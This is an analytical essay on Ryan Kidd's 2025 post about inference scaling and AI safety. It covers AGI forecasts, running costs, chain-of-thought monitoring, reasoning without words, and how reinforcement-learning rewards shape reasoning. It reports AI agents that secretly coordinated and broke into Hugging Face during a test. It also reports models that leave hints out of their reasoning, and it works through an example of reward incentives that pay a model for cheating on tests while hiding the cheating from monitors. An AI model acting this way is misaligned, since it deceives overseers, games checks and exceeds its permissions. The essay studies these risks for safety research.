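# Ryan Kidd's 2025 post on what inference scaling means for AI safety

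## What the post argued

Inference scaling means getting better answers from an AI model by using more computation on each problem when the model runs. Before 2024, developers improved their models mainly by training bigger ones on more data. In September 2024, OpenAI released a model whose answers improved as it worked longer on each question. Ryan Kidd published *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* on the forum LessWrong on 14 January 2025. In it, he asked whether the new method made advanced AI easier or harder to keep safe.

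Kidd was co-director of MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors, when he wrote the post. MATS now lists him as chief executive, president and co-founder. His doctorate is in physics, and he had done independent research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The MATS curriculum lacked material on inference scaling, and Kidd wrote the post quickly to fill that gap. He called himself "far from an expert" on its topics and asked readers for substantial feedback. The post is best read as a set of first guesses by someone well placed to know what safety researchers were worrying about.

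### Training, inference and the chain of thought

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training is the long and expensive process of adjusting those numbers. Inference is running the finished model to get an answer. The model writes its answer in small pieces of text called tokens, and each token takes more computation if the model has more parameters. The total computation for an answer therefore depends on the model's size and the number of tokens it writes.

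Inference scaling, also known as test-time compute, mostly works on the second of these. The model writes out intermediate reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Asked for 27 times 14, for example, a model might first write that 27 times 10 is 270 and 27 times 4 is 108, then add them. Without the chain of thought, it has to produce 378 straight away.

Researchers had for years prompted models to reason step by step, but OpenAI trained its o1 model to do so with reinforcement learning (RL), which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and switch approach when the first one failed. On the AIME, a 15-problem exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, the earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of problems on average. o1 solved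 74% with one attempt at each problem, 83% when OpenAI took the consensus of 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts.

Kidd's post reproduces a chart from that announcement. It plots o1's AIME accuracy against the computation spent at test time, and the points rise in roughly a straight line. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, however, so each step to the right multiplies the computation. An invented example shows what that means for the bill. Suppose a model solves 40% of problems when it spends one cent on each, and every tenfold increase in spending adds 15 percentage points:

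accuracy = 40 + 15 × log₁₀(cost in cents)

It then costs ten cents a problem to reach 55%, a dollar to reach 70% and ten dollars to reach 85%. All three gains look the same on the chart, but the first adds nine cents a problem and the third adds nine dollars.

A week after Kidd's post, Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) warned readers against being too impressed by such lines. Using brute force, by running an ordinary model hundreds or thousands of times and keeping the best answer, also makes accuracy climb in a near-straight line on a logarithmic axis. OpenAI had left the numbers off its horizontal axis, so outsiders could not work out how much better o1 was than brute force.

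### The state of play in January 2025

By the time Kidd wrote, OpenAI had also announced o1's successor, o3. These are the results he relied on:

| Test | Content | o3's result | Kidd's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces | Competitive programming | Rating of 2727 | 175th-best human competitor |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 25% | Hours of expert work per problem |
| GPQA | Physics, chemistry and biology questions | 88% | 70% for PhD-level knowledge |
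| ARC-AGI | Visual reasoning puzzles | 88% | 75% for an average paid online worker |

Those scores were records at the time but are now ordinary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 96% on GPQA and 98.5% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles.

The ARC-AGI result matters most for Kidd's argument because it was reported with the amount of computation used. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that OpenAI had the organisation test o3 at two settings. The model scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which took about 172 times the computation. This is a gain of roughly five percentage points for each tenfold increase in computation. OpenAI had trained the tested version on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles, and the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model.

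Kidd put the cost of the top setting at about $3,000 a puzzle. The software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted that the cheaper setting had cost $6,677 for 400 puzzles, or about $17 each. The top setting used 172 times as much compute, which would put its cost at a little under $2,900 a puzzle. ARC Prize, which has since revised its cost estimates, was paying people about $5 a puzzle.

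Kidd expected the price to fall because he thought inference costs were dropping about tenfold a year. At that rate, a $3,000 task would cost $3 in three years. Forethought expected a yearly drop nearer fourfold, combining a threefold gain from better algorithms with a 1.4-fold gain from cheaper computing. The same fall would then take five years.

He also expected the leading companies to spend similar amounts on training and on inference. He relied on Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, which makes a theoretical case for this. Suppose that ten times more training lets a company get the same quality of answer with ten times less inference. A company that uses 1 unit of computation on training and 100 on inference can then switch to 10 and 10, which cuts its total from 101 to 20. Moving away from an even split in either direction would raise the total.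 More generally, if β orders of magnitude of extra training save α orders of magnitude of inference, the total is lowest when training gets a share of α/(α + β). With α at 2 and β at 1, training gets two-thirds. One share would be far larger than the other only if the exchange rate were very lopsided. Epoch AI found no evidence that it was, though it allowed that the known ways of making the trade might run out.

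Kidd concluded that companies would keep working to make inference cheaper and that the new paradigm was "probably here to stay" unless it ran into hard limits soon.

### The seven predictions

Kidd's confidence varies a good deal from one prediction to the next, and several of the predictions hold only on a condition. In the order of the post, they are:

1. The arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, is largely unchanged but might be a year closer. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimate for "Strong AGI" had dropped by a year to mid-2031 when o3 appeared. On the prediction market Manifold it had dropped from 2030 to 2029. Both had been drifting up and down anyway, and Kidd claimed no better view than theirs.

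2. There will "probably" be less of a deployment overhang, the situation in which a model is expensive to train but so cheap to run that its owner can put huge numbers of copies to work at once. The writer Holden Karnofsky had described a future in which the computers that trained the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. Kidd thought frontier models would cost about 1,000 times more to deploy than expected, which makes such a swarm much less plausible. He worried less about AI that wins by numbers or speed, and slightly more about AI that simply reasons better than people do. He limited the claim to the first generation of AGI.

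3. Overseeing models by reading their chains of thought is "probably more useful", and this is "great for AI safety", on condition that developers ban chains of thought that are not in language. Kidd had in mind techniques such as Meta's Coconut, in which a model carries its reasoning forward as internal numbers and never turns it into words. He accepted that written reasoning does not always reflect what produced the answer, but thought that developers could improve this. He also hoped that human testers, with help from language models, could stop a model from hiding plans in innocent-looking text, or at least limit how complicated those plans could get.

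4. Smaller models are easier to steal but harder to misuse. One proposed defence against theft is a cap on how much data can leave a data centre, and a smaller model calls for a lower cap, which is harder to enforce. A thief would then need a great deal of money or hardware to get much out of the stolen copy. On balance Kidd worried less about the unilateralist's curse: the more actors who can take a harmful step on their own, the likelier it is that one of them does.

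5. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, might become easier or harder, and Kidd was "not sure" which. A smaller model has fewer neurons to label. If it has learned as many concepts as a large one, though, it must pack them more tightly, so that they overlap and become hard to separate. Researchers call this superposition.

6. Models might undergo more RL, but of a kind that is "probably safer", again on condition that the chain of thought stays in language. Kidd expected training to reward the steps of the reasoning (process-based supervision) and not only the final result (outcome-based supervision). He called this "weakly good news", a judgement he later withdrew in a note added to the post.

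7. Export controls, the US limits on selling advanced chips abroad, "will probably have to adapt". Kidd expected companies to use different chips for training and for inference, and rules written with training in mind may fit the second kind badly.

His overall verdict was that inference scaling is "weakly positive" for AI safety, as long as its effect on timelines is negligible.

### "o5" and "GPT-6"

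Predictions four to six are hard to score because they compare two models that did not exist. In January 2025 OpenAI had two product lines, GPT models that answered directly and o-series models that reasoned first. Kidd imagined a future model from each line. His "GPT-6" is a very large model that answers directly, and his "o5" is a much smaller one that performs just as well because it uses more computation on each answer.

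The trade is real. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that on certain tests, including GPQA, a model without a chain of thought would need ten times more training computation to match a reasoning model of similar scale. Here is an invented example of how the trade leads to Kidd's predictions. Suppose GPT-6 has two trillion parameters and answers a question in 1,000 tokens, while o5 has 200 billion parameters and uses 100,000 tokens. Each o5 token takes a tenth as much computation, but o5 writes a hundred times as many, so its answer takes ten times as much computation overall. The o5 model file is also a tenth of the size, so a thief would have less data to copy.

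OpenAI never ran this contest. Within a month of Kidd's post, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would unify the two lines. He said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that GPT-4.5 would be the last model without a chain of thought and that o3 would not be released as a separate product. But according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, Altman delayed GPT-5 in April and launched o3 and o4-mini on their own. GPT-5 followed on 7 August 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a product that combined a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chose between them. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a system of models* lists gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3. The two lines still existed at that point under a shared name, and OpenAI said it planned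 to build a single model soon.

The real GPT-6 has both the heavy training of Kidd's GPT-6 and the long chains of thought of his o5, and no equally capable version exists without both. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 after its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 specialised chips. Outsiders can't infer the number of parameters from the size of the training run, since a company can use the same computation for more data or more RL. In the comments under Kidd's post, readers had already disagreed about whether o3 was a bigger model than o1, and none of them could settle it.

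The two types also overlap for another reason. The technical report *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* distinguishes inference at deployment, which serves a user's request, from inference during training, in which a developer has a model work at length on problems and then trains on the results. Kidd wrote mostly about the first, while the commenter gwern thought the second was much of the point. A company that uses inference during training can train its next model, whatever the size, on what its slow models work out.

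Testers can still make some comparisons, because users can change how much Astra reasons while the weights stay fixed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports such a test on a set of unfamiliar games. With a minimal interface, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning off, 17.5% at the low setting and 62.7% at the maximum. The whole run cost about $50,000 with reasoning off and $26,000 at the maximum, perhaps because a model that works out a game sooner wastes fewer moves. More reasoning per step therefore does not always raise the total cost, a complication that Kidd does not consider.

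Predictions one, two, three and seven mostly concern things that anyone can look up: forecast dates, prices, what developers do with chains of thought, and the text of export rules. The price prediction is still hard to check, because Kidd wrote that deployment would cost 1,000 times more but did not say what price he had expected. Evidence on theft, interpretability and RL has to be indirect. It can come from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and count, from experiments on small and large networks, and from what companies disclose about their training.

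## AGI timelines and the cost of running frontier models

Kidd's first two predictions were that the date of AGI would change little and that the first AGI would be too expensive for its owner to run millions of copies at once.

### The forecasts since January 2025

Kidd took his main date from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a still-open question about when a developer will publicly announce a system that has passed several tests. A year after the post, in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd said he thought people could ignore most of the tests and look at just one, a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try their best to identify the machine.

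The median estimate has moved a good deal since his post:

| Date of forecast | Estimated arrival | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 (quoted by Kidd) | Mid-2031 | 6.5 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5.1 |
| October 2025 | May 2033 | 7.6 |
| March 2026 | August 2032 | 6.4 |
| December 2026 | April 2030 | 3.4 |

The latest date on Metaculus, 15 April 2030, is a little over a year earlier than the one Kidd quoted. He had guessed a difference of one year, but the estimate moved about three years in each direction in the meantime, so the match is probably luck. The forecasters were also very unsure in February 2025, giving a 25% chance of AGI before October 2026 and a 25% chance of AGI after April 2038.

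The swings also don't follow inference scaling in any obvious way. Between February and October 2025, OpenAI released o3 and GPT-5, and the estimate moved three years further into the future. Perhaps forecasters had expected more from those models.

Kidd continued to defer to Metaculus. In the interview, from about January 2026, he gave 2033 as his central estimate, with a 20% chance of AGI by 2028, and said he wouldn't bet against 2030. He compared MATS to an index fund, which spreads its money instead of backing one outcome. He still wanted researchers to focus on the earlier dates, because an early AGI would leave less time to prepare and so might be more dangerous.

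Several readers of Kidd's post thought he was deferring to the wrong people. One advised him to watch how researchers with a record of thinking about AGI, such as Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, had changed their forecasts after o3. Others suggested Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and gwern as well. Another reader objected that superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events, had beaten intelligence analysts in the analysts' own field. The replies disputed that evidence, and one also argued that AGI is unlike politics because most forecasters have no detailed idea of how AGI would work.

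Events have mostly supported Kidd's critics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had made a bolder forecast than most, predicting that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026, but the score reached 94% by September.

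AI experts did not always forecast well. Todd also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would first solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important problems. The people Kidd's readers had named did much better. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped to write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within two years. By Todd's account, events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he looked at. His scores cover measures such as benchmarks and revenue, because nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI itself.

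The same group has since brought its dates forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance.

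It is hard to say how much of this is due to inference scaling. Todd names four drivers of recent progress: larger training runs, RL, test-time compute and the software that lets a model work as an agent. All four continued to produce gains. Progress sped up in 2024, the year o1 was released, but RL and better agents arrived at about the same time. The November forecasts depend on AI doing AI research, and all four drivers contribute to that.

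One commenter on Kidd's post shortened their timelines because of o1. They had been counting on larger training runs and had been unsure whether another source of progress would turn up. Kidd suggests in the post that forecasting sites might already have allowed for inference scaling, since chain of thought was not new. That is possible, but a one-year effect would be hard to detect in a forecast that can move three years in eight months. Kidd's account of what forecasters believed in January 2025 is fair, but we can learn little from it about what inference scaling would do.

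### Several hundred million copies

The second prediction is a response to Karnofsky's argument, in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, that even AIs no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if they wanted to, because there might be so many of them. Many earlier writers had worried about an AI far cleverer than any human.

The argument starts from the difference between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. Karnofsky borrowed his figures from a report by Cotra and assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036. Training it would take 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy would take 10¹⁴ calculations a second. Once training is over, the owner can use the same amount of computation to run copies:

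10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each. Cold Takes puts this at 5–10% of the world's working-age population and more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel. The copies could then increase their number by earning money to rent more computers and by researching how to run more copies on the same hardware.

Kidd replied that frontier models would cost about 1,000 times more to run than expected. Each copy would need 10¹⁷ calculations a second, so the same amount of computation would run only 300,000 copies for a year. That is fewer copies than there are people, at least at first, but still more than Google's staff. If they could all do AI research, they might soon find ways to make themselves cheaper to run.

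A commenter argued that a company that switched its computers from developing models to running them could still have many very fast AIs. The commenter thought high costs might keep terrorists from doing this, but had always worried more about large companies and governments, which could afford it.

### What o3's price really measured

Kidd's evidence for high running costs was that o3 had cost about $3,000 per ARC-AGI puzzle at its top setting. OpenAI never sold the version that ARC Prize tested, so ARC Prize had to estimate its cost from the prices of other models. According to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*, the first estimate was about $3,400. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the prices of o1-pro, a much more expensive model, which implied a cost of up to $30,000 per puzzle.

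The ARC Prize page now lists a cost of $4,560 per puzzle for o3. The model used 5.7 billion tokens on 100 puzzles, or 57 million per puzzle, and the page prices them at $80 per million, the rate for o3-pro. Estimates for the same test run have been $3,400, $30,000 and $4,560 per puzzle, depending on the price list.

Those 57 million tokens were spread over 1,024 separate attempts at each puzzle. One attempt used about 56,000 tokens and cost roughly $4.50.

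A commenter on Kidd's post pointed out that running many copies in parallel is itself a way of scaling inference. At o3's top setting, for example, OpenAI ran the model 1,024 times on the same puzzle and combined the results. Kidd had in effect treated the cost of running a thousand copies as the cost of running one. With only six attempts, at a cost of about $26, o3 scored 75.7%, roughly the same as the average online worker in Kidd's own comparison. That weakens a reply he could make, that a single attempt was not good enough to count as human-level work.

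Another commenter expected costs to fall because o3 was so wasteful. It had written several novels' worth of reasoning to solve fairly simple puzzles, and the commenter thought a person thinking aloud would need less than a thousandth as many words. According to an ARC Prize statement quoted by Willison, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% in December 2025 at $11.64 a puzzle, about 390 times cheaper than o3 a year earlier. Kidd had expected costs to fall tenfold a year.

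A survey of ARC-AGI results by Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, gives these prices for the original puzzles:

| Model | Period | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| o3 preview, 6 attempts | December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Early 2026 | 96% | $7.17 |
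| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | 93% | $1.88 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | December 2025 | 84.7% | $0.17 |

Vahdati and colleagues think the 390-fold fall in cost largely reflects fewer parallel attempts, and the table supports this. o3's six-attempt setting cost only a little over twice as much as GPT-5.2 Pro, which also solved many more puzzles. A company can stop making a thousand attempts only once, so another 390-fold fall the next year is unlikely.

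If we apply the fall in price to Karnofsky's estimate anyway, 300,000 copies become 117 million. With Opus 4.6, which cost about 2,400 times less than o3's top setting, they become more than 700 million, over twice the number that Karnofsky started with. I would not take any of these totals seriously as a forecast. Prices include a seller's margin, while Karnofsky counted calculations. The fall in price was also measured on small visual puzzles that take a person a minute or two, and none of the models in the table could do every job that a remote worker can. The estimate also keeps the training budget fixed at 10³⁰ calculations. If longer reasoning lets a company reach human-level AI with less training, the company will have fewer computers on hand to run the copies.

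The exercise shows that the thousandfold figure is weak evidence. Kidd's argument depended on running costs staying high, but on the test he chose, they were lower after one year than he had expected them to be after two years.

### Costs at the frontier

Kidd limited his claim to the first generation of AGI, so his argument depends on whether the newest achievements are getting more expensive. The price of last year's abilities is not quite the right measure, because an ability might be expensive when a model first achieves it and cheap a year later.

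On the ARC tests, newer models have cost less to run than o3. Its run on 100 of the original puzzles would have cost $456,000, whereas GPT-6 Astra's best run on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 cost $26,000 in all. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles than the original, at $13.62 each. Cheaper systems have also caught up fast. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that the July 2026 model passed 90% on both the original puzzles and ARC-AGI-2 at "negligible cost per task". In the yearly ARC Prize contest, which limits entrants' hardware, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% to 91% in a year, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

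Longer tasks may be different. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used METR's measurements of AI models on software tasks. METR rates each model by its time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Ord divided the model's cost for a task of that length by the number of hours to get an hourly rate, which he could compare with about $120 an hour for a software engineer. For example, a model that costs $20 to run on a two-hour task has a rate of $10 an hour.

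Ord found that o3 cost $40 an hour on the tasks where it was cheapest, but $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour ones. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates. He called this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs at the frontier were rising exponentially.

I think "moderate" is generous. Ord had only a handful of models, and he noted that METR had estimated the OpenAI prices from o1's, which may have made the estimates several times too high. His method also uses the most an agent may spend on any one task, and many successful attempts cost much less.

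Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that a new model can be expensive to use at first, but argues that this doesn't last because the price of any given ability falls so fast. That seems right to me, but part of Kidd's prediction could still hold. The first AGI may well be too expensive to run in huge numbers when it appears. On the evidence so far, the protection this expense provides might last a year or two.

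### Models that stay inside the company

In the longest and most influential comment on the post, gwern made a different objection, that much of the point of a model like o1 was to produce training data for its successor.

In rough outline, a model reasons at length about a hard problem, hits several dead ends and eventually finds the answer. The company removes the dead ends and trains the next model on what remains. That model reaches the answer more directly, so it can spend long reasoning on harder problems. The company ends up with a model that is better and cheaper to run. gwern cited AlphaZero as a precedent, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Training it took vast computation, but the finished program played superhuman Go with only a little search.

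On this view, a company has a reason not to sell a model at all if it costs a thousand times as much to run. It can instead use the computers for more training and release a cheap version later. Outsiders might never see the models in between, and the overhang would return when the cheap version came out.

Other commenters doubted that the method would work everywhere. A company can test a program by running it and check a formal proof by computer, but it has no such test for a summary of a book. After his comment had spread widely, gwern added that he did not believe OpenAI had reached AGI or was about to, and that o1-style training might turn out to be a trick that raised test scores once.

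Ord makes the same distinction between selling and training in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, which first appeared as Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. If companies mainly use the extra inference to serve customers, he expects the first human-level models to have less impact, as Kidd concludes. If they mainly use it during training, Ord warns that governments may know less about the best models and that AGI may come sooner. Kidd's first two predictions would then both be doubtful.

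Companies were still selling their reasoning models in late 2026, though gwern had suspected that they might not bother. But in November Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI each also had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. The companies held these back because many employees believed they were unsafe to release and tests had shown they were hard to control, not for the reason gwern gave. Anthropic had already limited its Mythos 5 model to trusted partners in June because of what it could do in cyberattacks, as Sherwood News reported, while selling a restricted version to the public.

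A company can run many copies of a model without releasing it. The acceleration that Lifland and colleagues described came from AI used inside Anthropic, where outsiders can't count the copies or see what they cost. An unannounced AGI wouldn't count for the Metaculus question, which requires a public announcement.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 showed that copies can also work together without permission. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had been exchanging messages on their own board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

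This was very different from Karnofsky's scenario. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, and nothing suggests that they were trying to take power. But Kidd had become less worried about the danger from large numbers of AIs because he thought running that many would be too expensive. The agents at OpenAI caused a serious security breach with less than 1% of the 300,000 copies that his estimate allows.

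## Chain-of-thought oversight and reinforcement learning

Investigators reconstructed the July attack on Hugging Face partly by reading the chains of thought of OpenAI's agents. According to Peter Wildeford, policy director at the AI Policy Network, the investigators had few other ways to do this (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*). Kidd's third prediction was that inference scaling would make this kind of oversight more useful. His sixth was that the reinforcement learning behind inference scaling would probably be of a safer kind.

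### The case for reading a model's reasoning

A model that answers directly does all its work in activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and people can't read those. If it reasons first, it does part of that work in sentences. Kidd argued that if inference scaling moves more of a model's thinking into sentences, human overseers have more to inspect.

A model's chain of thought is useful for oversight because the model relies on it. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can do only so much computation in a single step, a limit that researchers call its depth. To get further, it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back in the next step. The chain of thought therefore serves as working memory, and a model will find it hard to plan at length without leaving a trace. OpenAI said in 2025 that reading chains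 of thought had helped it catch misbehaviour while training a new model.

Six months after Kidd's post, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind took much the same position in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They called reading the chain of thought an imperfect but promising method of oversight, warned that it might be fragile, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. They also asked developers to measure and report how well monitoring works on their models. According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, the European Union's code of practice has developers file this information with the EU's AI Office.

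### Whether models write down what they used

Kidd thought developers could probably make written reasoning more faithful. Three months after his post, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested how faithful such reasoning was.

Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer or an answer key hidden in the question's formatting. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the change, and the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it.

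The researchers then tried to increase faithfulness by using RL to reward a model for correct answers to hard problems. Faithfulness rose quickly at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set. Kidd was right that developers could improve faithfulness, but the gains from this method stopped early.

These low figures may make the danger look greater than it is. A model can copy a professor's answer without working anything out, so it doesn't need to mention the hint. But a complicated plan to deceive its developer would take many steps, and the model might have to write some of them down. The danger therefore depends largely on how much a model can work out without writing.

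### Reasoning without words

Kidd worried most that developers would stop having models reason in words. After each step, a model normally converts its internal state, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, into a single token and starts the next step from that token, which loses most of the detail. Meta's Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", skips the token and feeds the internal state back in as the next input.

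A commenter on Kidd's post described how Meta trained a model to do this. The model first learns to solve problems with written steps. Meta then replaces one written step with an internal state, then two, and so on. Meta doesn't specify what these states should contain, so the model learns whatever helps it reach the right answer. For 27 times 14, an ordinary model writes 270 and 108 before giving 378. A Coconut model instead passes along two lists of numbers before giving 378, so a reader can check the answer but can't tell how the model got it.

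In early tests, Meta's small model solved 34% of school mathematics problems with Coconut and 43% with written steps, though Coconut used about a third as many tokens. Coconut did better than written reasoning on one test of logical planning. Kidd thought that such techniques might soon reach frontier models and that using them could be "a tremendous mistake for AI safety", because developers would give up readable reasoning for a small gain in performance. He added that outsiders might not find out if developers used them, since OpenAI did not show users o1's chain of thought.

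No frontier model is publicly known to reason as Coconut does. The closest case is GPT-6 Astra. Two days before its release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used a technique called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer. A looped model passes each token through some of its layers several times instead of once, so it can do more computation before producing the next token. Unlike Coconut, it still produces a token at the end of each step.

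OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny the report, but replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim points out that GPT-4 couldn't do much in one step, so a model with at most twice its depth must still write down much of its reasoning. That is a fair defence of Astra, although outsiders have only Pachocki's word for the figure. Three months later, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra only as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

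The news alarmed safety researchers. Ryan Greenblatt said that, if true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts who spoke to Kahn were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

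Kidd's fear about secrecy has held up well. The public learned of the technique from an anonymous source and probably would not have noticed it by using the model.

### What the reward pays for

The RL prediction went wrong sooner. Kidd thought inference scaling might bring more RL, partly because using RL on the chain of thought might improve performance more cheaply than using it on the base model. This worried him somewhat because many accounts of how AI could become dangerous start with too much RL. A system rewarded for results may learn to seek power or cheat, since both can help it get results.

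Kidd was reassured because he expected this RL to be process-based. If developers reward the steps of the reasoning, a model gains nothing from a step they would reject.

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that the reinforcement learning (RL) would be largely outcome-based. RL changes how a model writes its chain of thought, but the developer can still base the reward on the answer alone. He thought that rewarding both the answer and the reasoning was less safe than rewarding only the answer, because it makes the reasoning less faithful. If a developer trains the reasoning to "look nice", he wrote, the model will learn euphemisms that carry the same information without alarming anyone.

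Suppose, for example, that a model has to write a program that passes ten tests. The problem is too hard for it, but it can cheat by copying the expected answers into the program. One grader gives a point if the tests pass. A second grader takes a point away if the model's reasoning mentions cheating.

| What the model does | Reward for result | Reward for steps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly and fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
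| Cheats and writes about it | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Cheats and keeps quiet | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Used alone, the first grader rewards cheating but not hiding it, so a human reader may still catch it. The second grader alone does not reward cheating. When both are used, the model gets the most reward by cheating and hiding it.

Another commenter thought Kokotajlo's argument conflated two properties, faithfulness and legibility. Rewarding results encourages faithfulness, because a model does better if it actually uses what it has written. It also works against legibility, because the model may find strategies or a shorthand that people don't recognise. In the example, it might write "hc tests" to mean that it will copy the answers, which is faithful but hard to read. Adding a reward for steps gives the model a reason to disguise such notes, perhaps as "take the simple route". The commenter was sure that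 this would hurt legibility but unsure how it would affect faithfulness.

Kidd accepted Kokotajlo's objection within days. In a note under the RL section, he wrote that he no longer believed RL on chains of thought "straightforwardly amounts to process-based supervision" and that more of it would be bad news for safety. He did not change the conclusion or the summary at the top of the post, which still calls this RL "probably safer", so both still present his earlier view.

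### What developers have rewarded

The first detailed evidence came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, about a week after Kidd's post. Its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, that learned to reason through RL alone. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct final answers, which a program could check in mathematics and coding, and for putting its reasoning in the right place, but did not grade its reasoning steps. R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 16% to 71%.

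DeepSeek had also tried rewarding individual reasoning steps, and listed this among its failures. Steps were hard to define and hard to check for correctness, and the model could easily exploit a grader that scored them. A commenter on Kidd's post concluded that developers have to let models ramble until they reach the correct answer, and that this explained the odd digressions and changes of language in the models' reasoning.

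DeepSeek used more than outcome-based rewards to train the finished R1, however. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. In a later stage, it also graded the whole response for harmlessness, including the reasoning. Kokotajlo was right that the reward came mainly from outcomes, but DeepSeek had also begun to reward the reasoning itself, as he feared.

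Other commenters mentioned rStar-Math, a system in which a second model scores each step by how likely it is to lead to a correct answer. If the system continues from a given step eight times and gets the right answer six times, the step scores 0.75. This looks like process-based supervision, but it lacks the human approval of each step that made Kidd think process-based supervision was safer. A trick that reliably produced correct answers would score well.

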